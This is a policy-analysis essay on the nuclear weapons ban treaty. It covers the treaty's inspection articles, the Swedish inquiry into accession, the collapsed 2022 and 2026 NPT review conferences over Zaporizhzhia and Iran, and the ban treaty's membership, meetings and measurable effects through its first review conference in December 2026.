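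Negotiators had to define the ban treaty's relationship with the NPT carefully. The preamble calls the NPT the "cornerstone" of disarmament and non-proliferation. The first draft also said that the ban treaty would not affect the rights and obligations of NPT parties. Delegates saw that the five nuclear-weapon states could read this as confirming a right to keep their weapons. Malaysia proposed, and the conference adopted, wording that protects members' obligations under existing agreements only "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". This doesn't help the five, because it covers only obligations and the NPT does not oblige them to possess nuclear weapons. It also would not protect an alliance commitment that involved nuclear weapons.

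Algeria, Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland and others also insisted on a paragraph protecting the right to peaceful nuclear energy. *The TPNW and access to nuclear energy* notes that this paragraph has baffled many anti-nuclear campaigners, because much of the same technology can serve a weapons programme. Governments that had complained for decades about export controls would probably not have taken part without it.

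### Article 3 and the Additional Protocol

The conference had to decide what inspections the treaty would require. Switzerland, Sweden and the Netherlands wanted every member to accept the Additional Protocol. Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela, none of which had the protocol in force, refused. They said they did not want to entrench the existing double standards.

Article 3 settles the matter without mentioning the protocol. It requires members to keep at least the IAEA obligations they have when the treaty takes effect. Together with Article 4, on states that give up nuclear weapons, it works like this:

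| State on joining | What it must accept |
|---|---|
| Has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol | Keep both |
| Has a comprehensive safeguards agreement only | Keep it; no duty to add a protocol |
| Has neither | Start negotiating a comprehensive agreement within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months |
| Had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 and has given them up, or joins with them | Conclude an agreement that gives credible assurance that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities |

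The rule prevents members from dropping inspection commitments already in force. South Africa, for example, could not drop its protocol while it belonged to the ban treaty. But the rule places the heaviest obligations on states that had already volunteered for more inspection. Brazil could join without accepting any new inspections. A state that had only applied the protocol provisionally, as Iran did under the 2015 nuclear deal, could stop applying it, because its protocol would not have been in force.

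States that disarm after the treaty's adoption face a higher standard. The assurance that Article 4 requires of them is close to the IAEA's broader conclusion, which the agency gives only to states with an Additional Protocol. There is a practical case for this, since a country that has made bombs knows how to make them again and may have hidden some nuclear material. But it also reverses the NPT's inequality, because former nuclear-armed states would accept the heaviest inspections, while the five nuclear-weapon states accept the lightest under the NPT. The higher standard does not apply to South Africa, which disarmed before the cut-off date of 7 July 2017.

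The argument from double standards was weaker in New York than it had been in Vienna or at the review conferences. A protocol required by the ban treaty would have applied to every member, with no exemption for a privileged five, and the states writing the rule had no nuclear weapons. Brazil and Egypt still refused. They could reply that the nuclear-armed states would stay outside the treaty, so a stricter rule would again burden only states that had kept their promises. But their refusal suggests that they did not mainly object to who wrote the rule. It also fits the more specific motives both had shown before, such as Brazil's wish to protect its centrifuges and Egypt's concern with Israel.

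By 2017 most of the world's states had an Additional Protocol, so the supporters of the stricter rule might well have won a vote on it. But Brazil was one of the six governments leading the negotiations, and Egypt had influence among Arab and African states. Keeping their support mattered more to most delegations than getting a good inspection clause. The ban's supporters had got rid of the formal veto, but states whose support they needed could still block a clause.

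The German branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition of several hundred groups that campaigned for the treaty, argued that requiring the Additional Protocol would disprove the charge that a ban weakened non-proliferation. Others at the conference suspected the branch of working for the German government, and ICAN as a whole took no position.

### Sweden's inquiry and the treaty's defenders

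In October 2017 the Swedish government asked a retired diplomat, Lars-Erik Lundin, to study what joining would mean. Lundin (2019), in *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde till konventionen om förbud mot kärnvapen*, identified four problems in particular:

- A state can belong to the ban treaty without belonging to the NPT, or leave the NPT and remain in the ban treaty.
- The treaty forbids nuclear tests but provides no way to detect them, and does not require members to join the test ban treaty, which has a monitoring system.
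- It omits the Additional Protocol, and so sets a lower standard for states that never had nuclear weapons than for those that did.
- Quarrels over how its disarmament clauses relate to Article VI could weaken support for the rest of the NPT.

Lundin also thought the ban on assistance was too vague for a country that cooperated closely with NATO members. He compared the treaty to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and contrasted it with the detailed Chemical Weapons Convention, which took many years to prepare. He concluded that Sweden should not join the treaty "in its present form".

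The treaty's defenders had begun to answer before he finished. *I skuggan av makten* (2018), a shadow report by Svenska Läkare mot Kärnvapen and IKFF, which run ICAN's Swedish campaign, includes a chapter by the Red Cross on inspections. According to the foreword, the chapter finds the treaty's inspection duties robust, reliable and equal to the NPT's. In another chapter, Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School argues that the treaty's ban on assistance covers only acts with a clear link to a specific forbidden activity, so Sweden could keep exercising with NATO forces, as Austria and Ireland did under the same partnership programme. She concedes that the negotiators left open whether a member may admit ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons.

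IKFF's *Report for the Swedish Parliament on Swedish Accession to the TPNW* adds that no other disarmament or non-proliferation treaty makes NPT membership a condition. This is a fair reply, and a state that left the NPT would still have to keep its inspections under Article 3 of the TPNW. ICAN's *The Swedish TPNW inquiry* (2019) attacked Lundin's methods, quoting scholars from Swedish Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament group, who complained that he had spoken to about 200 people and reported their opinions with little of the reasoning behind them. This criticism weakens his forecasts about Sweden's defence relations, but anyone can check his points about inspections against the treaty.

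Defenders of Article 3 compared it with what the NPT legally requires. It matches that standard and in one respect exceeds it, because it holds members to any Additional Protocol they have. Lundin found that it falls short of the best current practice. A treaty meant as a step towards a world without nuclear weapons needs the higher standard more than the NPT does, because in such a world a few hidden bombs would give a cheating state a far greater advantage. The negotiators accepted this reasoning for former nuclear-armed states but did not apply it to their own countries.

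### Why they wrote a treaty the nuclear powers would not sign

Egel and Ward (2022), in *Hierarchy, revisionism, and subordinate actors*, ask why small states put years of work into a challenge they could not enforce. They argue that weak states cannot climb to the top of an international hierarchy but can attack the ideas that make it seem natural. They call this "subversive revisionism" and compare it with the decolonisation movements. They expect it when ordinary attempts at reform have failed and the challengers have political resources.

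Both conditions were met by 2015. Twenty years of promises at review conferences had produced little, and the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns had left behind experienced diplomats, friendly organisations and humanitarian arguments. These conditions explain the timing better than resentment alone, since the NPT had been just as unequal in 1970.

Ritchie and Egeland describe a "diplomacy of resistance" that its organisers built deliberately. The idea grew out of lunches in 2009 and 2010 among people who had worked on cluster munitions. Norway's government then paid for research and helped ICAN, still a fairly small campaign, open an office in Geneva. Campaigners used the language of revolt, and South Africa spoke of "nuclear apartheid" at the 2015 review conference. The movement had its own hierarchy, in which a few states and organisations set the aim and civil society groups sceptical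 of a ban were typically excluded.

The rhetoric is weak evidence of what governments felt, because it was partly a way to recruit support. Hach's more useful interviews indicate that anti-colonial resentment played a substantial part, especially over nuclear tests in occupied territories, but that governments dropped it where it clashed with their own interests, for example in uranium mining. The treaty text gives a similar impression. The negotiating states recognised no privileged class of nuclear-weapon states and removed a sentence that might have preserved one, but they also praised the NPT, protected nuclear energy and declined to tighten inspections of themselves. Egeland, writing alone, calls the treaty in part a symbolic response to the nuclear powers' failure to keep their disarmament commitments, a reading on which broken promises mattered as much as unequal status.

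Critics answer that a symbolic treaty gives no leverage. *The TPNW enters into force*, published by IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, points out that the treaty binds only its members, all of which had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. This is close to right as a legal matter, though the treaty adds duties on stationing, assistance and victims. Egel and Ward agree that the treaty is unlikely to persuade nuclear-armed states directly, and they expect its effects to be unpredictable. This forecast is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to test, because almost any later change in attitudes could count as support.

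The opponents' behaviour suggests that they thought the treaty could hurt them. Before the mandate vote, the nuclear-weapon states pressed their allies and some of the ban's supporters not to take part, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought the treaty would have no effect. They had most to fear in allied democracies, where campaigners could turn a legal ban into a domestic political issue. Dutch campaigners got their government to attend the negotiations in New York, but could not get it to vote for the treaty.

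## The 2022 and 2026 review conferences fail

After 2017, the governments that had written the ban treaty kept attending NPT review conferences, where they still needed the consent of the five nuclear-weapon states. The next two conferences, in August 2022 and in April and May 2026, each broke down on the last day over a war. Russia rejected the 2022 text because it mentioned a Ukrainian power station that Russian troops had occupied. In 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States and Israel had bombed.

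### Russia and the Zaporizhzhia plant

The tenth review conference was due in 2020, but the pandemic delayed it until 1 August 2022. By then Russia had been at war in Ukraine for more than five months, and its army had held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, since March. At the end of the first week, delegates in New York learned that shells had hit the plant. The war also concerned the NPT directly, because Russia had given Ukraine security assurances in 1994 in connection with Ukraine joining the treaty without nuclear weapons, and because IAEA inspectors now had to check nuclear material at an occupied plant.

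Ukraine and dozens of other countries wanted the final document to blame Russia by name, but they settled for weaker language. The last draft stressed "the importance of ensuring control by Ukraine's competent authorities", according to Rosa Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*. In the final days, the drafters had included a direct call for Russia to return the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant to Ukraine, but they later removed it.

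Russia had asked for every paragraph on Ukraine to be deleted, however neutral. Mukhatzhanova (2022), in *10th NPT Review Conference*, thinks Russia decided early to accept no reference to Ukraine, and then waited for the conference to collapse over another issue. No other issue caused a collapse. Egypt and the United States had quietly agreed on wording for the Middle East, the issue that caused the 2015 conference to fail, and other unhappy delegations took their objections to the president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, while there was still time to find a compromise. Russia did not bring him its amendments until the afternoon of the last day, 26 August.

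That evening the Russian delegate, Igor Vishnevetsky, insisted that many countries disagreed with "a whole host of issues" in the draft (Associated Press, *Russia blocks final document at nuclear treaty conference* (2022)). Over the next few hours, one delegation after another said it had been ready to adopt the text.

### What the 2022 draft offered

The 35-page draft contained only one disarmament promise with a date, that the United States and Russia would negotiate a successor to New START before that treaty expired in 2026. Many African, Latin American and European governments had asked for benchmarks and timelines, though few proposed specific ones. The five nuclear-weapon states rejected any benchmarks or timelines. China also blocked a call to stop producing fissile material for weapons while talks on a production ban were pending.

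Delegates argued at length about nuclear threats, because President Putin had made several since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States, Britain and France wanted to condemn threats meant to coerce or blackmail, but not those that "serve defensive purposes". Austria, Costa Rica and Ireland wanted to condemn all nuclear threats. They feared that condemning only some would imply that the standing threat behind nuclear deterrence was acceptable. The draft asked the five recognized nuclear-weapon states only to refrain from "inflammatory rhetoric".

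The ban treaty caused less trouble than many had expected. Its members had said beforehand that they would focus on the promises made at earlier review conferences. They proposed text recognising that the ban complements the NPT and helps carry out Article VI, but accepted a short statement that the ban treaty existed and had entered into force.

The New Agenda Coalition would have reluctantly supported the draft. Austria's delegate, Alexander Kmentt, complained that the nuclear-weapon states could agree on little except "no forward movement on nuclear disarmament". Mukhatzhanova points out that this was the second conference in a row at which non-nuclear states were prepared to accept a disappointing text to reach agreement. She warns the nuclear-weapon states not to count on that again.

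### The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) records further strikes in February, March and April. When the eleventh review conference opened on 27 April, Iran was still offering terms for ending the war.

The NPT does not mention military attacks on nuclear facilities, but these sites were under IAEA safeguards, and one of the attackers was a depositary of the treaty.

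In its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that the American strikes had set a "dangerous precedent" and weakened non-nuclear-weapon states' confidence in the treaty and its inspections. China had an obvious interest in embarrassing the United States, but the concern is reasonable. A government considering the Additional Protocol might now wonder whether the fuller declarations it requires could help an attacker choose targets.

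The United States and its allies emphasised Iran's conduct. The IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran had enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade, and it had not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, replies that Western governments were demanding access to places the bombing had made impossible to inspect. Both sides share responsibility for the gap in the agency's knowledge, because the attacks interrupted its record of where Iran's nuclear material was and Iran then kept inspectors from rebuilding it.

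### The dispute over a vice-president

Each review conference elects 34 vice-presidents, whose duties are largely ceremonial. The NAM had included Iran in its list of nominees months earlier. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told ATN News (2026) that concerns about Iran had emerged only about a week before the opening. Some delegates feared that the United States would demand a vote. The rules allowed one, but no review conference has ever held one.

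The United States objected at length but did not force a vote. Christopher Yeaw called Iran's election "beyond shameful", as reported in AP's *US and Iran clash over Tehran's nuclear program* (2026). Australia and the United Arab Emirates supported him, while Britain, France and Germany expressed concern. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, objected to the United States serving as a vice-president. Russia, which had stood alone in 2022, complained that others were singling out Iran.

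Iran got the post, and a footnote in the conference's report records that four states dissociated themselves from Iran's election. The argument took far less time than the agenda dispute of 2005, but it committed the United States and Iran to hard public positions before anyone had seen a draft.

### From 13 pages to eight

Viet tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier conferences. He circulated a first draft on 5 May, early in the second week, and, unlike the presidents of 2015 and 2022, did not move the bargaining into a small private group. The text shrank from 13 pages in the first draft to eight in the fifth and last. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that most of the cutting came on 21 May, when the number of operative paragraphs fell from 93 to 45.

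Some of the deleted text was padding, such as lists of other conventions. Much of the rest was about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball, who reported from the conference, write that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments, although they disagreed about almost everything else. Each had its own objections, as Rauf and the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* recount:

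- The United States tried to remove support for the test ban treaty and regarded limits agreed with Russia alone as out of date.
- Russia opposed text on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems, and wanted the "ultimate" rather than the "total" elimination of nuclear weapons.
- China objected to a call for arms control agreements that would include all five.
- France said that it could not accept any reference to the ban treaty or to the humanitarian consequences of using nuclear weapons.
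- Britain joined France in arguing that the main danger to the treaty was the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

The table compares the earlier drafts with the last one.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament talks | Called for urgent action and noted the lack of good-faith negotiations | Called for "constructive dialogue" that could help later arms control |
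| American and Russian arsenals | Asked both to keep to New START's limits for now | Not mentioned |
| Permanent possession | Said that the treaty's indefinite extension did not imply a right to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely | Left out |
| First use of nuclear weapons | Called for policies against it | Left out |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Called for it at all times | Mentioned only discussion of new technologies |
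| Allies hosting nuclear weapons | Noted that parties were discussing the practice | Left out |
| Reports by the five | Gave each of the five a session for questions at every review conference | Provided for private discussion, at the next conference only |
| Additional Protocol | Called it, together with a comprehensive agreement, the "enhanced verification standard" for a state that has both | Called joining a voluntary, sovereign decision and encouraged it |

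The passage on disarmament talks ended up weaker than Article VI because it asked the five nuclear-weapon states only for dialogue, not negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames this on "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" by the five against other states. Even Canada called on the five to "honour their word".

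The five nuclear-weapon states did not get everything they wanted. Most other parties insisted on keeping language that supported the test ban treaty, and a brief reference to the 2017 nuclear ban treaty stayed in despite French and American objections.

The final draft returned to the 2010 position on the Additional Protocol, which suited the governments that refuse the protocol. Brazil and Egypt did not have to block a whole document to get this result. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post comparing the drafts, calls the loss of the phrase about a verification standard regrettable.

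### The sentence about Iran

The first draft had given both sides something. It expressed concern at the Board's finding against Iran and asked Iran to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. It also noted "grave concerns" about the attacks on Iranian facilities and asked states to exercise restraint.

The second draft, on 13 May, dropped both the Board's finding and the reference to attacks on Iran. It urged all states not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities anywhere. Iran protested at this change and refused to accept a text that named it in connection with concerns about its nuclear programme.

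On 21 May Viet proposed a new paragraph that called for a return to compliance without specifying whose, but ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy saw this as a middle course, tougher in tone than the earlier text but short of the explicit condemnation that some Western and Gulf governments wanted.

The sentence would have added little to Iran's existing duties under the treaty, although the word "never" leaves no room for withdrawal. Iran mainly objected that the document named only Iran and left out the attacks. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. The United States also refused to let the document condemn the bombing.

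Viet settled similar disputes by deleting the contested text. In the last draft he removed a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons and another on the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected to them. The deletions angered Japan, South Korea and several European governments. Removing the Iranian sentence too would probably have lost him US support.

### The president withholds the text

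Viet circulated the last draft at about midnight before the final day, 22 May. Only the paragraph on Iran was in square brackets, which mark wording the parties have not agreed on. In the morning the conference dealt with routine business and decided to meet again in 2031. Viet then said the draft would not achieve consensus and suspended the meeting for more talks.

The delegates returned around five in the afternoon. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, if Viet had submitted the draft as it stood, Iran would have had to reject it in public, as Russia had rejected the 2022 draft. If he had taken the sentence out, the United States would have had to do so. He chose not to submit any text. He told reporters that no state had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was no consensus, and that he had wanted to maintain his "neutrality". Rauf reports that the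 idea of not submitting a text came from China.

This spared both governments some embarrassment, but also meant that nobody had to show whether they would have accepted the rest of the document. The American delegate said that his country had been ready to join a consensus on the last draft and accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage", according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Iran's mission blamed "obstructionism by the US and its allies" (Dawn's *Iran says US pushed UN nuclear non-proliferation talks into 'free fall'* (2026)).

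The United States then proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. This would have saved the discussions of reports by the five nuclear-weapon states, one of the few gains for states without nuclear weapons. Japan agreed, but Russia and China opposed splitting up the package, and Viet found no consensus for the proposal either.

### How people judged the 2026 failure

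Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The New Agenda Coalition said it would have expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states, since many states without nuclear weapons had shown a good deal of it.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the main cause, but suggests that North Korea or Zaporizhzhia might have blocked the final document if Iran had not. It argues that a meeting run by consensus will almost always deadlock when governments ask it to take sides in a war. It contrasts 2026 with 1985, when Washington and Moscow put their quarrels aside and the parties agreed on a final document, even though Israel had earlier destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. Agreement is therefore possible after an attack on a safeguarded site, but Israel was outside the treaty,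 whereas in 2026 one attacker was taking part in the conference and could veto any criticism of itself.

Rauf considers the Iranian dispute only the "proximate" cause. He thinks the deeper problem is that the five nuclear-weapon states no longer accept disarmament as part of the bargain, and he cites an American closing remark that the NPT "is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". That view explains why the draft was so thin, but it explains less convincingly why the parties did not adopt it, because states without nuclear weapons had been willing to accept thin drafts in 2015 and 2022.

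Others saw continuing support for the treaty. Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* reports that the NAM, the European Union and the Southeast Asian states regretted the result at the close but reaffirmed the NPT. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the parties' legal obligations remain in force without a final document. Chatham House noted that many states had defended the test ban, and that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. British Pugwash's *Looking back at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) also found positive signs for the treaty's future.

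Elbahtimy calls the argument that the treaty can do without agreed documents "self-soothing," because the treaty's strength depends on governments' willingness to invest in it. Kimball takes a position between these views, finding that governments support the treaty strongly in words but follow through weakly. A government can easily reaffirm a treaty in a closing speech, so the speeches are poor evidence either way. It matters more whether states without nuclear weapons keep admitting inspectors and forgoing the bomb, as nearly all of them have through four failed conferences since 2005.

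### The four failures compared

| Year | Immediate cause | Who objected | Was unequal treatment the stated ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Delay over whether to review the promises of 2000, then disputes about Iran and the Middle East | United States, Egypt and Iran | Partly. Egypt defended past disarmament promises and wanted action on Israel; the United States and Iran had other grounds |
| 2015 | A deadline for a conference on a Middle East zone | United States, Britain and Canada | No. They objected to the deadline and to terms that they said the region had not agreed |
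| 2022 | References to the Zaporizhzhia plant | Russia | No. Russia called the criticism of it political and one-sided |
| 2026 | A sentence naming Iran, and silence about the attacks on it | Iran and the United States, though the president never submitted the text | Partly. Iran complained that the text singled it out and ignored attacks by two nuclear-armed states; the United States cited Iran's violations |

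In 2015 and 2022 nuclear-weapon states objected, joined in 2015 by Canada. Egypt and Iran belong to the NAM, but in 2005 and 2026 they were defending interests of their own. The NAM as a whole did not reject the last draft at any of the three conferences since 2010. Its usual complaint about disarmament took up many hours of debate but did not finally prevent agreement.

The complaint could still have made agreement harder by giving most parties little reason to push for the document. Elbahtimy noticed "widespread indifference" to the last draft among governments that normally support the treaty. If the draft had contained stronger disarmament promises, those governments might have pressed Washington and Tehran harder to compromise. But this effect was probably small. In 2022 almost every party was ready to adopt a disappointing text, and that did not persuade Russia to accept it.

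Unequal treatment had a more direct effect in the dispute about Iran. According to Rauf, most parties could not accept demands on Iran that did not acknowledge the attacks. He strongly criticises the Western position, and there was no vote to confirm his claim. But China, Russia and the Arab states all raised the attacks or objected to singling Iran out, so Iran was much less isolated than Russia had been four years earlier. Many of these governments had reasons to distrust Iran's nuclear programme, but they also saw a state without nuclear weapons facing criticism for breaking the rules while the two nuclear-armed states that had bombed it faced none.

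The dispute between the United States and Iran explains the 2026 failure better than general resentment of the five nuclear-weapon states does. The two countries would still have disagreed about the sentence on Iran even if the five had agreed to cut their arsenals by set dates. If the United States and Iran had settled on other wording, the parties would probably have adopted the eight-page draft, despite its weakness on disarmament. Adopting it would have done little to reduce the resentment, because the five had already removed most of what other states had asked for.

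## The ban treaty in force, 2021 to 2026

The ban treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, 90 days after Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify it. Its members have since held four large meetings and reached agreement at each, while the NPT's parties failed to agree on a final document in 2022 and again in 2026. Agreement is easier for the ban treaty's members because the governments that object to the treaty stay outside it and have no say in its documents. It is harder to tell whether the treaty has changed how those governments think and behave.

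### Members and absentees

The treaty had 75 parties when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). These 101 states are just over half of the 197 that could join. The treaty passed the halfway mark on 26 September 2025, when Kyrgyzstan signed and Ghana ratified, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reported.

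The ban treaty is now gaining members slowly. Ghana was the only new party in 2025 and Tonga the only one in 2026. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) notes that the treaty has recently gained ratifications at much the same pace as the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention did at the same age, though it still has fewer members than either had then. Unlike the ban treaty, the NPT had three nuclear-armed members from the day it entered into force.

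The Monitor, a research project run by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, also sorts the states outside the treaty by how they vote on it in the UN General Assembly:

| Region | States | Parties | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 18 | None |
| Americas | 35 | 26 | 3 (Argentina, Canada, United States) |
| Asia | 45 | 14 | 7 (China, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Pakistan, South Korea) |
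| Europe | 47 | 5 (Austria, Holy See, Ireland, Malta, San Marino) | 33 |
| Oceania | 16 | 12 | 1 (Micronesia) |

At least 60 of the 75 parties to the ban treaty also belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone. When Kyrgyzstan signed, its foreign minister called the step a "natural continuation" of creating the Central Asian zone. But more than 40 zone members have not ratified the ban, including Argentina, Australia and Singapore. The Marshall Islands, which relies on the United States for its defence, joined the South Pacific zone in 2025 but has not signed the ban, despite its history as an American test site.

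None of the nine nuclear-armed states or 33 umbrella states has joined the treaty. Twenty-nine of the umbrella states are in Europe, which largely explains the region's opposition. The obstacle is relying on an ally's nuclear weapons, not an alliance with the United States in itself, since the Philippines and Thailand are American allies and parties to the treaty.

Some governments that voted for the text in 2017 have also stayed out of the treaty. Sweden and Switzerland have not signed, and Sweden has since joined NATO. Of the four governments that kept the Additional Protocol out of Article 3 (Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela), only Venezuela has become a party. Brazil signed in 2017 but has not ratified, and Egypt and Iran had not signed by the end of 2025. So most of the governments the concession was meant to win over have not accepted even the weaker obligations.

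### The meetings of 2022, 2023 and 2025

The members first met in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. They condemned all nuclear threats, explicit or implicit, and adopted a 50-point plan. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the plan includes national contact points, working groups, a scientific advisory group and a commitment to keep talking to states that rely on nuclear deterrence.

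They also decided how long a nuclear-armed state that joined would have to disarm, which had been left open in 2017. It would have up to ten years to destroy its weapons, with a possible extension of up to five more. A state hosting another country's weapons would have 90 days to have them removed. These deadlines have had no effect so far because no nuclear-armed or hosting state has joined.

At the second meeting, in New York in late 2023, members asked Austria to lead consultations on their own security concerns about nuclear weapons. The earlier humanitarian conferences had concentrated on the suffering that nuclear weapons cause, while American allies had defended the weapons as necessary for security. The ban's members now claimed security interests too, because they would suffer from a war between other countries but had no influence over whether it happened.

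They took this argument further in New York in March 2025, declaring that deterrence "is posited on the very existence of nuclear risk" (quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW meeting of states parties sets out the next phase of work*). This describes deterrence accurately, since a threat that carried no risk would deter nobody. Defenders of deterrence accept the risk but think a major war would be more likely without it. The two sides disagree about how these dangers compare, and neither can measure them well.

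Between meetings, the members work in small groups. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where nuclear weapons were once tested, lead the group on victims and contaminated land. The members have made slower progress on verifying disarmament. The treaty requires them to designate an international authority for this, but in September 2026 they were still discussing which institutions and techniques to use, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026), a newsletter by a Japanese disarmament campaigner.

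### The first review conference

The review conference met at the UN in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as president. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Besides the members and signatories, 46 states attended as observers, but the nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

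In the declaration, the members challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They expressed alarm at the modernisation of arsenals and at talk that could normalise the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. They also warned that artificial intelligence in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the risk of war, and called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The NPT conference in May had dropped a similar call from its final draft.

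The decisions were mainly about how the members would organise their work:

- They agreed on a voluntary mechanism for international cooperation and assistance, and a work plan for bringing in more members (Parke (2026), in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*).
- They made the 15-member scientific group permanent and adopted guidelines on helping victims of different ages and sexes, according to Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*.
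- They chose Indonesia to chair the next meeting, in late 2028, by the same account.

Under the voluntary mechanism, the UN will match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments, charities and others that offer help. For example, a village near a former test site could register a need for cancer screening, and a country with spare equipment could respond. Nobody has to offer anything, so the mechanism could fail for lack of donors.

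The members did not set up the international trust fund they had been discussing since 2022. Teige (2026) writes in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* that a report to the conference had recommended creating a fund financed by voluntary contributions, with a committee to negotiate its rules for approval at a later meeting. Perera reports that the conference created such a committee. The fund will probably not be set up before 2028.

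Nine years after the treaty's adoption, victims still have no assured source of money under it. The delay is understandable, because the states that carried out most of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests have not joined the treaty, and many of its members are poor.

### Three meanings of success

People who disagree about whether the treaty works are often measuring different things. Some look for disarmament, meaning fewer weapons. Some look for legal success, meaning binding rules that limit what states may do. Others look for stigma, meaning that governments, companies and the public come to regard nuclear weapons as shameful, whether or not any rule binds them. The members made stigma an explicit aim in Vienna, where they resolved to keep "stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons", as quoted by ICAN.

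Supporters expect stigma to lead eventually to disarmament, as they believe it did with landmines. On this view, the treaty could be increasing stigma even while arsenals grow. But this reasoning makes it easy to excuse poor results, so it matters whether there is good evidence of stigma at all.

### Arsenals and spending

The treaty has not produced any disarmament. In Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), researchers estimated the world's warheads as follows:

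| | Early 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads | 12,187 | 144 fewer |
| Available for military use | 9,745 | 141 more |
| Deployed on missiles, submarines or at bomber bases | 4,012 | 108 more |

The total fell only because Russia and the United States dismantled some warheads they had already retired. The number available for use is a better measure. It reached its lowest point in 2017, the year the conference adopted the ban, and has risen every year since, by 473 in total. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals in 2025. France announced in March 2026 that it would increase its own for the first time in decades.

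ICAN estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states also increased their spending on nuclear weapons by about 11% in 2024, to just over $100 billion.

China's expansion, the war in Ukraine and the collapse of American and Russian arms control explain these increases much better than the treaty does. Most of the treaty's supporters did not expect nuclear-armed governments to disarm within a few years, but there is no sign that the treaty slowed any of their programmes.

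### What the law has changed

The treaty binds its members, and they seem to comply with it. Norwegian People's Aid identified 43 states whose conduct in 2025 conflicted with the prohibitions, and all of them were outside the treaty. Compliance was easy for most members, which had no nuclear weapons and no plans to host any.

The legal gain is also smaller than the membership suggests. Most of the parties had already promised their neighbours, under a nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, not to possess or host nuclear weapons. For them the ban mainly adds the prohibition on assisting nuclear-armed states and the duties to victims. It adds more for Austria, Bangladesh, Ireland and Malta, which had no zone treaty barring them from hosting another state's nuclear weapons.

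Some lawyers hope that the prohibition will grow into customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states because states generally follow them out of a sense of obligation. On the day the conference adopted the text, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend ever to join and would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. A state that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it. All nine nuclear-armed states remain outside the treaty and their allies vote against it each year, so a rule that binds every state looks remote.

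The treaty, like the zones, could matter more if a member's politics changed. For example, a future Kazakh government under pressure to host Russian warheads would have to withdraw from both the ban treaty and the Central Asian zone before agreeing.

### Public opinion

In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), Baron, Gibbons and Herzog surveyed 1,333 people in Japan. About 75% wanted their country to join the treaty, 18% were opposed and 7% were undecided. Some respondents first read the government's arguments against joining, or information about what other people thought, but none of these messages brought support below half.

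American opinion was less firm. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), by the same researchers, reports an experiment with about 1,200 Americans. People who had heard nothing against the treaty tended to support it, but official criticism or the views of others in their social group could weaken that support. An American president who opposed the treaty could therefore probably persuade much of the public.

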